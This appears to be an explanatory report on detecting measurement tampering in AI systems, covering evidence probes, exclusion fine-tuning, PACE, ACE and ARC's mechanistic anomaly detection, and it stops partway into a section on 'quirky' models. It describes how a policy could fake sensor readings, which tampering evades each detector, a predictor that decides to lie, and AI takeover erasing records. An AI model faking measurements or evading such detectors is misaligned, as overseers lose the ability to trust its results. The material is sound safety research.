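Training the evidence probe leaves most of the untrusted set unused, so Roger and colleagues tried adding the episodes in which every measurement is negative, labelled as free of tampering. These would give the probe a wider range of examples that contain hard actions but no false positives. This worked about as well as the original method on the vault data but failed on the stories, possibly because some stories contain hackers who try to convince the auditor that the AI missed its target. If they succeed, all the measurements are negative because of tampering, and the label is wrong.

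Adding the all-positive episodes to the training data, labelled as consistent, did not work either. The detector will have to judge all-positive episodes, so a probe trained on them would not have to generalize from one kind of episode to another. But in the vault data, the probe would also train on 2,000 fakes labelled as free of tampering and only 3,000 inconsistent programs labelled as suspicious.

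For the stories, the researchers also tried a better definition of evidence, using GPT-4's answers about whether the auditor would see "strong and unambiguous evidence" of tampering in each of the three checks. With these answers, a story could count as tampering even if all the measurements were negative. The researchers also stopped counting a negative result for the transactions and positive results from the bank as a contradiction, because an AI may earn its profit honestly and still have untidy records. Neither change made a significant difference.

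The last variant trained the whole model instead of a linear probe. This could in principle find signs of tampering that the activations do not represent in a simple form, but it lowered the scores on the vault and text properties datasets. The whole model may have generalised worse because it is flexible enough to compute from the individual measurements whether they will disagree, which the linear probe is too simple to do.

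### When tampering fails all at once

The method needs tampering that consists of separate parts, so that some can fail while others succeed. Suppose a policy has to fool three checks with three tricks, each of which works half the time, independently of the others. All three tricks succeed in one-eighth of attempts and all three fail in another eighth, so the remaining three-quarters leave inconsistent measurements. If a single action fools either all three checks or none, the measurements are never inconsistent. For example, a hacker who gains control of the computer that collects the readings can change them all, while one who fails to get in changes none, and the failed attempt looks like an honest failure.

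Roger and colleagues think it is realistic that each measurement has to be faked separately, as in the text properties dataset. They are less confident about handling tampering that interferes with every measurement at once. They also acknowledge that some kinds of tampering may leave no evidence even when they fail. A policy whose tampering nearly always succeeds also leaves few episodes with inconsistent measurements for a probe to learn from.

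A method that does not use the contradictions would avoid this problem. ACE, which Daniels and colleagues proposed in 2025, ignores the measurements on the untrusted set. It trains two classifiers to be right on the trusted set, then finds the untrusted episodes on which they are most likely to disagree and trains them to disagree there with more confidence. The aim is for one classifier to follow the outcome and the other to follow the measurements. Since the measurements are never negative when the diamond is safe, the training encourages disagreement in only one direction.

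On the vault data, ACE came within 0.01 of the evidence probe's AUROC. On the stories, it clearly beat the simple baselines but did worse than the evidence probe. Daniels and colleagues suggest that ACE may be useful against an AI sophisticated enough never to leave traces of failed tampering. However, ACE's user must assume a minimum share of episodes on which the classifiers should disagree. The researchers set this to 10%, which was about the true share of fake positives among the untrusted episodes. A developer would have to estimate that share, and if the estimate is too high, ACE trains the classifiers to disagree about honest episodes.

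### Innocent contradictions and outside attackers

Measurements can also contradict each other without any tampering. If one camera's battery runs out while the diamond is safe, the episode goes into the same class as one with a hacked camera. With enough such cases, the probe could learn to recognise flat batteries. It would then give a low score to a real positive whose description mentions an old battery that happened to last, and a high score to a successful hack with no battery trouble. A developer can leave out contradictions with a known innocent cause, as Roger and colleagues did with the transaction records, but only by knowing in advance how the measurements fail.

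Attacks by other people are harder to deal with because the evidence of tampering is genuine. If a thief tries to take over the cameras and the AI stops him, the diamond stays in the vault and both cameras correctly show it. But if the AI had defended the cameras less well, their pictures might have contradicted each other, as they might if the AI had hacked the cameras itself and made a mistake. Roger and colleagues acknowledge that their approach cannot tell these two cases apart. A probe that responds to signs of attempted tampering may therefore give a low score to an AI that protected both the diamond and the cameras.

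Some of the stories come close to this case. When the hackers fail to mislead the auditor and the AI has earned its profit, the story is a real positive that describes a lot of tampering. The evidence probe did better than the other methods on this dataset, but the overall AUROC does not show how it ranked these stories. Roger and colleagues think that attacks by outsiders are irrelevant in most scenarios. Where they occur, a developer would want to train the AI to defend the measurements, which would require the detector to identify who was tampering.

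## Methods that try to isolate the outcome inside the model

The evidence probe learns to recognise tampering from attempts that partly failed. A detector could instead look for the outcome itself in the measurement predictor's activations, and would not need examples of failed tampering. This approach relies on the second hope behind tampering detection, that the measurements agree for a different reason in fake positives than in real ones.

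### One cause or three

If the diamond is in the vault, its presence explains all three positive checks, but if it is gone, each positive check needs another explanation, such as a replaced function or a hard rock. Roger and colleagues give the example of a video of a person. The details of a genuine video fit together because a person was in front of the camera, while a forger has to make them fit together some other way.

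The hope is that the measurement predictor works in a similar way, first working out whether the diamond is in the vault and then using the answer to predict every check. Let D be the internal variable that holds this answer. To predict the results of tampering, the model also needs clues t1, t2 and t3, each of which is 1 if the code fakes the corresponding check and 0 otherwise. A small logic circuit can then predict each check:

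check *i* is positive = D OR tᵢ.

OR gives 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1, and AND gives 1 only if all of them are. The model also predicts whether all three checks will be positive, and it could do this in two ways:

direct circuit: D OR (t1 AND t2 AND t3)

indirect circuit: (D OR t1) AND (D OR t2) AND (D OR t3)

The direct circuit gives 1 if the diamond is there or if all three tricks are present. The indirect circuit predicts the three checks separately and then combines the predictions. By the distributive law of logic, the two circuits give the same answer for every input, so no test of the model's predictions could show which one it uses. But only the direct circuit has a separate connection from the diamond variable to the joint prediction, and a developer might be able to keep that connection while removing the one from the tricks.

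Roger and colleagues are unsure about this premise, which they say may not be coherent without further assumptions about how the predictor represents the diamond. The predictor might also process untrusted episodes entirely differently from trusted ones. For example, it might track the items in the list when the code only adds and removes items, but use a separate set of learned patterns when the code replaces functions. There would then be no single variable D for a detector to find.

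### Exclusion fine-tuning

Exclusion fine-tuning tries to train a model whose joint prediction depends on D and not on the clues. It trains a measurement predictor as usual, but leaves out the loss on the joint prediction for every untrusted episode in which all the measurements are positive. The developer doesn't need to know which of these episodes are fake, because the method treats them all the same way.

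In the notation used for the baselines, the method chooses θ and φ to minimise the sum of two averages:

the average of CE(p₀, a) + CE(p₁, m₁) + ... + CE(pₖ, mₖ) over the trusted set and the untrusted negatives,

plus the average of CE(p₁, m₁) + ... + CE(pₖ, mₖ) over the untrusted positives.

An untrusted negative is any untrusted episode with at least one negative measurement. The paper's formula mistakenly takes both averages over the trusted set and the untrusted negatives, which would leave out the untrusted positives altogether. The sentence before the formula also mistakenly says that the negatives are excluded from the joint loss. Excluding them would defeat the purpose, because the model would still learn to make a positive joint prediction for every fake. Roger and colleagues give the correct version in an appendix.

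Here is what the joint prediction would be for each kind of untrusted episode if the method worked as intended on the direct circuit, and what it would be for the indirect one:

| Untrusted episode | D | Clues | Joint loss? | Direct circuit without the clues | Indirect circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real positive | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | No | 1 | 1 |
| Honest failure | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Partly failed tampering | 0 | 1, 1, 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
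| Fake positive | 0 | 1, 1, 1 | No | 0 | 1 |

In the direct circuit, the connection from the clues to the joint prediction matters only for fake positives, where the joint loss no longer applies, so training does not encourage the model to build it. Training does encourage a connection from D to the joint prediction, because the trusted set contains episodes in which the diamond stayed.

Trusted programs only contain simple ways for the diamond to survive. The individual losses on the untrusted positives train the model to predict single checks on harder programs, which could teach it to set D correctly for more complicated ones. The joint prediction uses the same variable, so it would then improve on those programs without being trained on them directly.

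In the paper's main text, the model never builds the unwanted connection, while in the appendix, further training lets it decay. Decay is less reliable because if the connection is inactive on every episode that has a joint loss, it causes no errors there, so the loss does not directly penalize it.

Training a measurement predictor further on the trusted set produced a slightly better detector than training the original language model on that set directly. Roger and colleagues had thought the further training would hardly change a good predictor, since it already made good predictions on the trusted set. The result suggests that further training can change the model more than they expected, but doesn't show what changed inside it.

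### Why it worked on the vault

Exclusion fine-tuning had a Real vs Fake AUROC of 0.89 on the vault data, well above the simple baselines but below the evidence probe's 0.93. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* reports that it did not work on the other three datasets. On the stories, both it and the simple baselines were either useless or tended to rank the fakes higher. The researchers believe that the stories and text properties both have the shared-cause structure, so a lack of that structure does not obviously explain the failures on these two datasets.

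Another experiment led Roger and colleagues to conclude that their explanation for the method's success on the vault is unlikely to be right. They kept the first part of the method, which trains the joint prediction on everything except the untrusted positives, and left out the second part. The AUROC was 0.90, about the same as before. If the method had worked by improving D on the untrusted positives, leaving out the second part should have lowered the AUROC.

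A simpler possibility is that the model learns from programs with inconsistent measurements that tricks usually mean the diamond is gone, much as the evidence probe does. A missing diamond is almost the only reason for a negative measurement, so nearly all the labels in the joint loss are correct for the outcome. In the vault data, the joint prediction trains on 5,000 trusted programs and 10,000 untrusted negatives. Of these negatives, 3,000 have inconsistent measurements, so false positives on single checks are paired with the label "not all positive".

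But all 2,500 positive examples in this training are trusted programs, so the model could also learn that any unfamiliar code means a negative label. It would then give low scores to both real and fake positives. This may be part of the problem with the stories, because the trusted ones are in very simple English and the model could learn that only simply written stories have a positive label.

Roger and colleagues point out that the method must fail if the model uses the indirect circuit. The trusted episodes use the AND that combines the predicted checks, and the individual predictions on untrusted episodes use the ORs. Training therefore keeps every part of the circuit, and the joint prediction for a fake positive is still 1.

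This may well be the more natural circuit for their models. A model makes each individual prediction at a separate position in the text and the joint prediction at the last position. A language model can use activations from earlier positions, so the three individual predictions may already be available to combine when it makes the joint prediction.

### Probing after concept erasure

Another way to find the outcome is to remove information about the measurements from the activations. A probe trained on the trusted set may simply predict whether all the measurements will be positive. Probing after concept erasure (PACE) deletes that information before training the probe.

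The deletion starts with the average activations of the untrusted positives and of the untrusted negatives. The difference between the two averages gives a direction in the space of activations:

d = (average *h* over the untrusted positives) − (average *h* over the untrusted negatives),

n = d / ‖d‖.

Here *h* is the list of activations for an episode and ‖d‖ is the length of *d*, so *n* points the same way as *d* but has a length of 1. The method then removes from every *h* the part that lies along *n*:

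π(h) = h − ⟨h, n⟩n,

where ⟨h, n⟩ is the sum of the products of the corresponding numbers in *h* and *n*. Finally, it keeps the measurement predictor fixed and trains a linear probe on π(h) to predict *a*, using only the trusted set.

After the projection, the untrusted positives and negatives have the same average activations, so no linear probe can achieve a lower cross-entropy loss on them than a constant guess. A probe computes a raw score for each episode, which σ then turns into a probability. Because this score is linear in the activations, its average is the same for both groups. The loss is a convex function of the score, so within each group the loss at the average score is never higher than the average loss. Giving every episode the average score would therefore do at least as well as using the probe.

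Because *d* comes only from untrusted episodes, the argument that the projection removes this information applies only to those episodes, although the paper describes it as removing the information on the trusted set too. If the projection also removed everything a linear probe could use on the trusted set, the last step would have nothing to learn. PACE can work only if some difference between trusted positives and trusted negatives survives the projection, and that difference is meant to be the outcome.

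### When erasure leaves enough to learn from

Suppose only two activations matter. One is 1 if all the measurements are positive, and the other is 1 if the diamond is in the vault. A real positive is then (1, 1), a fake positive is (1, 0) and a negative is (0, 0). Trusted positives are also (1, 1), so a probe trained on them could use either activation.

In the vault's training data, a fifth of the untrusted positives are fake. The untrusted positives therefore average (1, 0.8), and the negatives average (0, 0). Projecting out the direction (1, 0.8) leaves a single axis, with real positives at 0.16, negatives at 0 and fake positives at −0.62. A probe that learns to score trusted positives above trusted negatives will therefore give fake positives the lowest scores.

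How well this works depends on how common the fakes are:

| Fakes among the untrusted positives | Real positives | Negatives | Fake positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.007 | 0 | −0.70 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0 | −0.62 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0 | −0.45 |

If fakes are rare, "all the measurements are positive" and "the diamond is there" are almost the same property in the untrusted data, so removing one removes nearly all of the other. The trusted positives and negatives are then only 0.007 apart, and in a real model, random variation or an unrelated feature could easily produce a larger gap. With more fakes, the two properties overlap less and the probe has a clearer signal.

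This agrees with PACE beating the evidence and dirtiness probes on the vault data when Roger and colleagues made fakes common relative to real positives. PACE may be most useful after a policy has learned to tamper often, which is also when a developer would most need to know about the tampering.

With the usual proportions, PACE had a higher average AUROC than exclusion fine-tuning on the vault, but its results varied more across the eight versions of the dataset. On the stories, it clearly beat the simple baselines but did somewhat worse than the evidence probe.

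The researchers also tried deleting the direction used by a linear classifier trained to predict *a* on the untrusted set, but this did not work. One likely reason is that deleting a direction makes the two averages equal only if that direction is parallel to *d*. Otherwise some difference remains, and another linear probe may be able to find it.

### Two classifiers that learn to disagree

ACE, the method of Daniels and colleagues, relies on disagreement between its two classifiers. It doesn't assume that the outcome has its own variable or direction inside a measurement predictor.

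The idea comes from a more general problem in machine learning. Suppose that all the labelled photos of waterbirds show water in the background and all the labelled photos of land birds show land. A classifier that looks only at the background can get every label right. So can one that looks only at the bird, but the two could disagree about unlabelled photos of waterbirds on land. In tampering detection, the trusted set corresponds to the labelled photos, "all the measurements are positive" corresponds to the background, and the fake positives correspond to the photos in which bird and background do not match.

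Two earlier methods also train classifiers to disagree. DivDis, from Lee et al.'s *Diversify and Disambiguate*, trains several classifiers that fit the labelled data but make different predictions on new data. It then picks one using extra information, such as a few labels for the new data. *Agree to Disagree* introduced D-BAT, which trains models to agree on the training data and disagree on data from elsewhere. These methods differ from ACE mainly in how much disagreement they encourage.

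### The loss and the minimum rate of disagreement

For each episode, let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that the two classifiers give to the diamond being in the vault. For the untrusted episodes, ACE computes the probability that classifier 1 answers "no" while classifier 2 answers "yes":

P = (1 − q₁)q₂.

It then selects the *k* episodes with the highest P in each batch, where *k* is a fixed share *r* of the batch, rounded down. The full loss is

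the average of CE(q₁, a) + CE(q₂, a) over the trusted set + λ × the average of [−log(1 − q₁) − log q₂] over the *k* selected episodes,

where λ sets the weight of the second part. With *r* = 0.1 and a batch of 64 untrusted episodes, *k* is 6. Suppose the classifiers give one of the selected episodes the probabilities 0.3 and 0.8. Its loss is then about 0.58, and training pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1. At 0.05 and 0.95, the loss would be only about 0.10. The other 58 episodes add nothing to this part of the loss, so the classifiers are free to agree on them.

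Encouraging disagreement in only this direction also lets the developer choose between the classifiers. To make this choice, DivDis needs extra information such as labels, which an overseer doesn't have for untrusted episodes. In ACE, the classifier that answers "no" when the two disagree should be the one that follows the outcome, so the developer uses classifier 1 as the detector. This rule would be less reliable if measurements were sometimes negative for innocent reasons.

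Daniels and colleagues compare the three methods by asking when the correct pair of classifiers gets the lowest possible loss. For tampering, the correct pair would be one that perfectly predicts the outcome and one that perfectly predicts whether all the measurements are positive. For ACE, this pair has the lowest loss if *r* is no higher than the true share of fake positives. The classifiers disagree about every fake and nothing else, so all the selected episodes are then fakes and the loss is zero.

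D-BAT penalises agreement on every unlabelled example, so the correct pair of predictors has the lowest loss only if the outcome and the measurements differ in every case. DivDis penalises any statistical relationship between the two sets of predictions. But the outcome and the measurements are closely related in the vault data. The diamond is there in 80% of the untrusted programs with all checks positive and in almost none of the others. If the two properties were independent with the same overall frequencies, they would differ in half of all untrusted programs, but they differ in only a tenth.

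Giving the correct pair the lowest loss does not guarantee that training will find it. In ordinary training on the trusted set, a classifier that predicts the outcome also has the lowest loss, but so does one that predicts the measurements, because both fit the labels perfectly. ACE narrows the choice further, but other pairs can still have zero loss. For example, classifier 1 could output "no" whenever the code replaces a function, whether or not the diamond is gone. If no trusted program replaces a function, the trusted set would not correct this mistake.

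### Setting the rate without labels

On the standard Waterbirds dataset, where the labelled photos include some birds on the wrong background, the choice of *r* made a large difference:

| Method | Average accuracy on bird type | Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 51.1% |
| ACE with *r* = 0.1 | 88.9% | 53.9% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 67.7% |
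| ACE with *r* = 0.5 | 92.8% | 70.9% |

A low value of *r* avoids penalising the correct pair, but it also does much less to make the classifiers separate. A developer therefore can't set it too low or too high.

Daniels and colleagues propose estimating *r* from unlabelled data. The developer trains ACE with a range of values for *r* and measures its loss on validation data. The loss should stay about the same as long as *r* is below the true rate. Once *r* is too high, the classifiers have to disagree about cases where the two properties match, which should be harder to learn, so the loss should rise. The developer then chooses the highest value before the rise.

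The validation loss indicated the true rate very well on two synthetic image datasets and moderately well on two datasets of real photos. But the researchers chose their threshold for a rise in loss ad hoc, using information about the true rate and the test results. They also tested the procedure only on images, not on the tampering datasets.

The same validation loss can help choose other settings. For ACE, the total loss on labelled and unlabelled validation data almost perfectly predicted accuracy on five image and text datasets, but a lower loss on the labelled data alone tended to go with worse test results. Choosing a tampering detector by its performance on the trusted set could mislead a developer in the same way, because a classifier that only follows the measurements can get every trusted episode right.

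### ACE on the tampering datasets

Daniels and colleagues tested ACE and DivDis on the vault and the stories, using language models with 350 million and about 1 billion parameters. They tuned both methods on the validation loss, without using outcome labels for the untrusted set, and averaged the results over eight random seeds.

| Method | Vault | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence probe | 0.985 | 0.961 |
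| ACE | Within 0.01 of the evidence probe | Below the evidence probe, well above the simple baselines |
| DivDis | Below ACE, above the simple baselines | Further below ACE, above the simple baselines |

ACE's result on the vault is impressive for a method whose loss doesn't use the measurements on untrusted programs. It also treats the three checks as one, so in principle it could work with a single measurement. DivDis beat the simple baselines on both datasets, which is better than its theory would predict, since its loss penalises the correct pair.

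Daniels and colleagues describe ACE as working without access to untrusted measurements. They also trained a measurement predictor, as the 2023 methods require, but the paper is unclear about whether ACE's classifiers started from this predictor or from the original language model. If the classifiers started from the predictor, ACE benefited indirectly from the untrusted measurements, and its result would be weaker evidence that a detector can work without them.

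The experiment did not include exclusion fine-tuning or PACE. Their 2023 scores are a poor guide to how they compare with ACE, because the evidence probe scored higher in this rerun than in 2023.

The whole untrusted set is also harder than the trusted set, not just the fake positives. In the bird example, an unlabelled photo with a matching background looks much like a labelled one, but in the vault, even an honest untrusted program may contain code that neither classifier has seen with a label. The classifiers may then disagree about the program because they generalise differently, and ACE's loss can reinforce that disagreement. Daniels and colleagues suggest also training the model to represent trusted and untrusted episodes more similarly, but they did not test this on tampering.

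The mix of unlabelled data matters for this whole family of methods. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* found that DivDis and D-BAT are both highly sensitive to the distribution of the data. In tampering detection, that distribution would change as the policy learned. If tampering became rarer, a previously safe value of *r* would become too high, and ACE would start training its detector to give low scores to honest episodes.

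## Checking whether the measurements agree for the usual reason

A detector could learn how the predictor normally arrives at positive measurements and flag any episode in which it arrives at them some other way. Such a detector may not need to find the outcome inside the predictor. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed this strategy for eliciting latent knowledge in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 post by Paul Christiano.

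### The usual reason

Christiano starts with trusted episodes, in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault because it really does. In the predictor's output for these episodes, different cameras show the same diamond from matching angles, and its position hardly changes from one frame to the next. Random pixels would almost never look like this, so something in the predictor's weights must produce the pattern.

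One explanation is that training rewarded the predictor for matching reality. This is true, but it applies equally to fake positives. Christiano wants an explanation that refers only to the weights and the inputs: which quantities the predictor computes, how they depend on one another, and why the result is a steady picture of a diamond. The proposal then has four steps:

1. Collect trusted episodes in which the predictor predicts that the diamond will appear safe.
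2. Find an explanation, π, of why it makes this prediction so often.
3. For a new episode with the same prediction, check whether π accounts for it too.
4. If it does not, treat the episode as possible tampering.

In a predictor that simulates physics, pictures of a diamond normally stay the same from frame to frame because light keeps reflecting off an unchanging arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture still stays the same, but only because someone built the fake to reflect light in the same way. Even an atom-for-atom copy would break the usual explanation, which is that the atoms stay in place because small disturbances cannot move them. The swap is a large disturbance that happened to end in the same arrangement.

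Anomaly detection usually looks for unusual inputs. This method instead treats an input as suspicious if the predictor processes it in an unusual way, whether the input itself looks strange or ordinary.

### Explanations that nobody has to understand

No person has to read π, so it can be enormous and use concepts that have no human names. But a computer must be able to find it and check whether it applies. Requiring π to be a mathematical proof would be too strict, since nobody expects to prove that a large network treats objects as permanent.

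ARC's main candidate is the heuristic argument, a weaker form of reasoning than proof that gives an estimate later arguments can revise. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) builds it on the default assumption that two quantities are independent unless there is an argument that they are related. Mathematicians already reason this way informally. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) cites Terence Tao, who used the same assumption to argue, without proof, that the ABC conjecture in number theory should be true.

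Suppose a vault has a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond, and the predictor expects each to be positive in half of the trusted episodes. If the two were independent, both would be positive in a quarter of them. In fact both are positive in half, so there is a covariance to explain:

P(both positive) − P(camera positive) × P(plate positive) = 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.

We might base an argument on the fact that both predictions depend on one internal variable. Accounting for this raises the estimate from a quarter to a half, which explains the covariance. We can make this argument without saying that the variable represents a diamond.

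When Christiano made the proposal, ARC had no adequate definition of an explanation. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* notes that no formal framework existed for such arguments and leaves open whether any estimator meets all the requirements it sets out. Work on what a good estimator should do with a given set of arguments was still in progress in the 2024 paper. So steps 2 and 3 describe what an algorithm should achieve but don't yet provide one.

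### Rob the Robot

Roger and colleagues illustrate the idea with an imaginary character, Rob the Robot. Rob knows exactly how the predictor works on trusted episodes and nothing else. He answers only formally precise questions, so nobody can ask him directly about the diamond, even if he has a concept of it. He stands for a part of the detector that has to be an algorithm.

The overseer shows Rob how the predictor computed the first measurement and asks him to deduce its predictions for the others. In the real positive from the vault programs, Rob sees the predictor compute that the robber takes only the glass. He recognises this step from the trusted programs, where the contents of the list also determine the hardness and name checks, so he expects both to be positive.

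In the fake positive, the predicted shine of 5 comes from a replaced function. Rob has never seen the predictor do this, so he can't use it to infer the results of the other two checks. The predictor still predicts that both will be positive. Since the usual connection between the measurements cannot explain this agreement, the overseer has a reason to suspect tampering.

Roger and colleagues consider exclusion fine-tuning the simplest attempt to capture this intuition. Rob depends on the same uncertain premise, that the predictor first infers something about the vault and then uses it for every check.

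### Many reasons instead of one

A real predictor will have many reasons to predict a diamond, and tampering may be one of them. Even if nobody tampered in any trusted episode, the predictor may have assigned tampering a small probability. A full explanation of its predictions would then include tampering, so it would also account for a fake positive.

Christiano's solution is to consider every part of the explanation that could be the honest part. The developer chooses a number ε larger than the share of trusted predictions that bad reasons could account for. A set of reasons is "plausibly good" if it explains at least 1 − ε of the effect on the trusted data. If any plausibly good set fails to explain a new prediction, the detector flags the episode.

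For example, suppose three reasons account for the trusted predictions:

| Reason the diamond appears safe | Share of the effect |
|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% |
| A lock stops the robber | 9.5% |
| Someone tampers with the sensors | 0.5% |

With ε = 1%, a plausibly good set must explain at least 99% of the effect, so it can leave out tampering but not the lock. The detector flags an episode that depends on tampering and accepts one that depends on the lock. But if the lock accounted for only 0.8% of the effect, a plausibly good set could leave out the lock instead of tampering, and the detector would flag an honest defence. Christiano considers these false alarms manageable when the new episodes resemble the trusted ones, because a developer can choose a smaller ε or ask for plans whose reasons are about as common as in the trusted data.

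The choice of sets also has to be limited. If the detector could define a set by any rule, it could use "all the reasons, except in this one episode". That set would explain all the trusted data and none of the new prediction, so the detector would flag every new prediction.

### Honest plans that are new

False alarms are a bigger problem when an AI protects the diamond in a new way. If nobody attempted a robbery in the trusted episodes, a clever defence against a robber is as unlike those episodes as tampering is. Christiano writes that the detector may then "work too well" and flag both.

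In the comments on the post, Vaniver argued that this would be the typical case. A new drug for an incurable cancer cannot cure patients for the usual reason, because there are no earlier cures to compare it with. Christiano replied that the patient can be healthy for a new reason, as long as they appear healthy on camera for the usual one. The detector therefore has to distinguish the part of the causal chain that may be new from the part that must stay the same.

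He thinks this is impossible with a single sensor, because "the usual reason" could refer to any point on the causal path to its reading. With two sensors, the detector can trace the causes of each reading back to the point where the two paths meet. For the camera and the pressure plate, this point is the diamond being safe.

His suggested test considers partial explanations that explain nearly all of the sensors' agreement on the trusted data and also explain each sensor's reading separately in the new episode. Among these, the detector selects the one that explains as little as possible of the sensors' agreement in the new episode.

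| | Clever defence | Tampering with both sensors |
|---|---|---|
| What explains each reading | The defence keeps the diamond safe, and the diamond produces the reading | The tampering produces the reading |
| Can the explanation leave the agreement unexplained? | No, because the trusted data already require the link from the diamond to the agreement | Yes, because the trusted data do not require a link from tampering to the agreement |
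| Flagged? | No | Yes |

This is Rob's reasoning in statistical form, and it shows why a method might need several measurements. ARC thought the idea was plausible for simple kinds of explanation, but mostly set it aside until ARC had a clearer account of how explanations work.

Another possible test is to look for the contradictions that half-finished tampering tends to leave. The detector would delete some of the AI's actions and check whether the cameras would then disagree, according to the predictor. A plan with 20 actions has about a million subsets, so the detector would need an efficient way to search them.

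Like the evidence probe, the deletion test would miss tampering that depends on a single action, such as hiring someone to fake both cameras, and would wrongly flag an AI that defended the cameras against an outsider.

### Can the usual reason hold when the diamond is gone?

In the same discussion, Ramana Kumar objected that π could explain a new prediction even though the diamond was gone, because an explanation in terms of weights need not match what people mean by "the diamond stayed in the vault". The apparent object permanence in π might come from circuits that behave that way only on the trusted data. The predictor might also have a concept of a diamond that people would reject if they understood it.

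Christiano was willing to assume that the predictor's concepts are as strange as possible. He replied that the detector checks every plausibly good part of the explanation, so it fails only if all of those parts explain both the trusted predictions and the fake one. He asked for a concrete example, starting with what physically happens to the diamond and which circuits would cover both cases, and said he tentatively thought that none exists.

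Vikrant Varma described a case in which a predictor reasons deceptively. On every trusted episode, it considers whether to tell the truth and decides to do so, so this deliberation is part of the usual reason for its predictions. The same deliberation later leads it to lie. Christiano answered that the decision never varies on the trusted data, so a partial explanation can replace it with the constant "tell the truth". This explains every trusted prediction but not the lie, so the detector flags it.

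That answer works because the decision is a separate part of the computation, so one can hold it fixed while the rest varies. It would not help if the same computation handled both the real diamond and the fake.

Kumar also suspected that the proposal was unfalsifiable. A counterexample would need a predictor that "knows" the diamond is gone while the usual explanation still applies. But if the usual explanation fails by definition whenever a predictor knows the diamond is gone, no such predictor can exist. Christiano disagreed that the issue was only one of definition. One could look for a model that clearly makes and carries out a complex plan to tamper, even though no heuristic argument distinguishes its predictions from ordinary ones. Such a model would count against the proposal however "know" is defined.

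This is a fair reply, but nobody can run the search properly until someone defines a heuristic argument. For now, both sides have to rely on examples from areas where the mechanisms are easier to see.

### Mechanisms that may be impossible to tell apart

ARC's best example, in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, is the Fermat test, a quick way to check whether a number *n* is prime. To run the test, you pick a smaller number *a* and divide aⁿ by *n*. If the remainder is *a*, then *n* passes. For example, when *a* is 2, the number 7 passes because 2⁷ = 128 leaves a remainder of 2, but 9 fails because 2⁹ = 512 leaves a remainder of 8.

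Every prime passes for every *a*, and so do a few other numbers, called Carmichael numbers. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560. In general, a number *n* passes for every *a* if no prime divides it twice and *p* − 1 divides *n* − 1 for each prime factor *p*. (ARC leaves out the condition about repeated factors, without which 9 would qualify.) A prime meets these conditions trivially because its only prime factor is itself, while a Carmichael number meets them through a series of coincidences.

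In ARC's analogy, passing the test represents positive measurements, being prime represents the intended outcome, and being a Carmichael number represents tampering. There are 168 primes below 1,000 and only one Carmichael number, so a random number that passes is almost certainly prime. But a search between 4 and 1,000 for a multiple of 3 that passes for every *a* would find only 561, the Carmichael number. A search for plans with positive measurements could likewise turn up tampering, even if tampering is very rare among random plans.

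Better tests exist. The Rabin-Miller test would examine 2¹⁴⁰, which leaves a remainder of 67 when divided by 561. Since 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561. Modulo a prime, the only square roots of 1 are 1 and −1, so 561 is not prime. ARC is concerned that training might find something like the Fermat test without finding the better one. Until the 1970s, mathematicians also had the Fermat test but not the Rabin-Miller test.

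Some coincidences are easier to expose. In the comments on the 2022 post, Christiano discusses the determinant, a number computed from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), it is ad − bc. The determinant is zero for rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) because the two products happen to cancel, and for rows (1, 2) and (0, 0) because of where the zeros are. Replacing the non-zero entries with random numbers almost always makes the first determinant non-zero, but the second stays zero.

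ARC knew of no two clearly different mechanisms that an efficient test couldn't distinguish. But it gave only about a 20% chance that some precise version of the claim "different mechanisms can always be told apart" is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. Most kinds of tampering might be easy to recognise even if the general claim is false, so the 20% is not an estimate of the chance that detection works.

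If tampering were truly indistinguishable, other methods would fail too. Training a reporter to be honest would not help, because no efficient reporter could give the right answer. Understanding the network would not help either, because the information an overseer needs would not be available in any usable form.

ARC discusses three ways around this. One is for developers to make the measurements so robust that tampering is harder than doing the task, with other AI systems helping to find weaknesses. ARC worries about a world in which the most capable systems would tamper if they could, and only the defenders' greater physical power prevents it. AI systems that succeeded in taking over could also erase whatever the sensors had recorded.

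Developers could also make the measurements just robust enough that no plan fakes them by accident. A policy could then fake them only by aiming to, and a detector might find that aim in the policy even if the predictor does not represent the difference between tampering and a real outcome. But the policy might learn to propose plans that work without representing why they work.

The last suggestion is to define what it means for an AI to know what is going on, build a detector that works whenever the AI knows, and verify that it does. An AI that tampers successfully without any idea whether the diamond is there would be very strange. ARC describes this suggestion as a vague catch-all.

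### Finding an explanation

Even if the mechanisms can be told apart, someone has to find the explanation. Christiano thought there was a good chance that no method could find it. He was still optimistic about the approach, partly because it looked like no other ELK method would work in the cases where this one seemed to fail.

Chess shows how hard this could be. Suppose a slow, trusted program chooses its moves by searching every possible continuation, and a fast neural network has learned to choose the same moves. An anomaly can then be defined exactly as any move that the slow program would not choose. But the network has nothing that corresponds to the slow program's search, so it is hard to see how the network's weights could explain why the two agree. If an AI also uses web searches or asks people for help, the explanation would have to cover facts about the world outside the network.

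Another reader, Charlie Steiner, asked whether the detector would need to be a second AI, which would then need a third to check it, and so on. Christiano replied that the plan involves no second AI. It involves two search problems: finding an explanation, and then finding a part of it that fails on the new input. A computer can verify the solutions to both, so he expected them to be easier to solve safely. ARC did not plan to solve them with the same AI techniques as the main task, and he agreed that doing so would bring further problems with deception. His answer therefore depends on ARC finding another way to search.

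### Alice and Bob

Researchers have also tested simpler detectors that need no formal explanation. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer questions correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule when the name is "Bob". For example, Bob adds 1 to the first digit of every sum, so his answer to 12 + 14 is 36.

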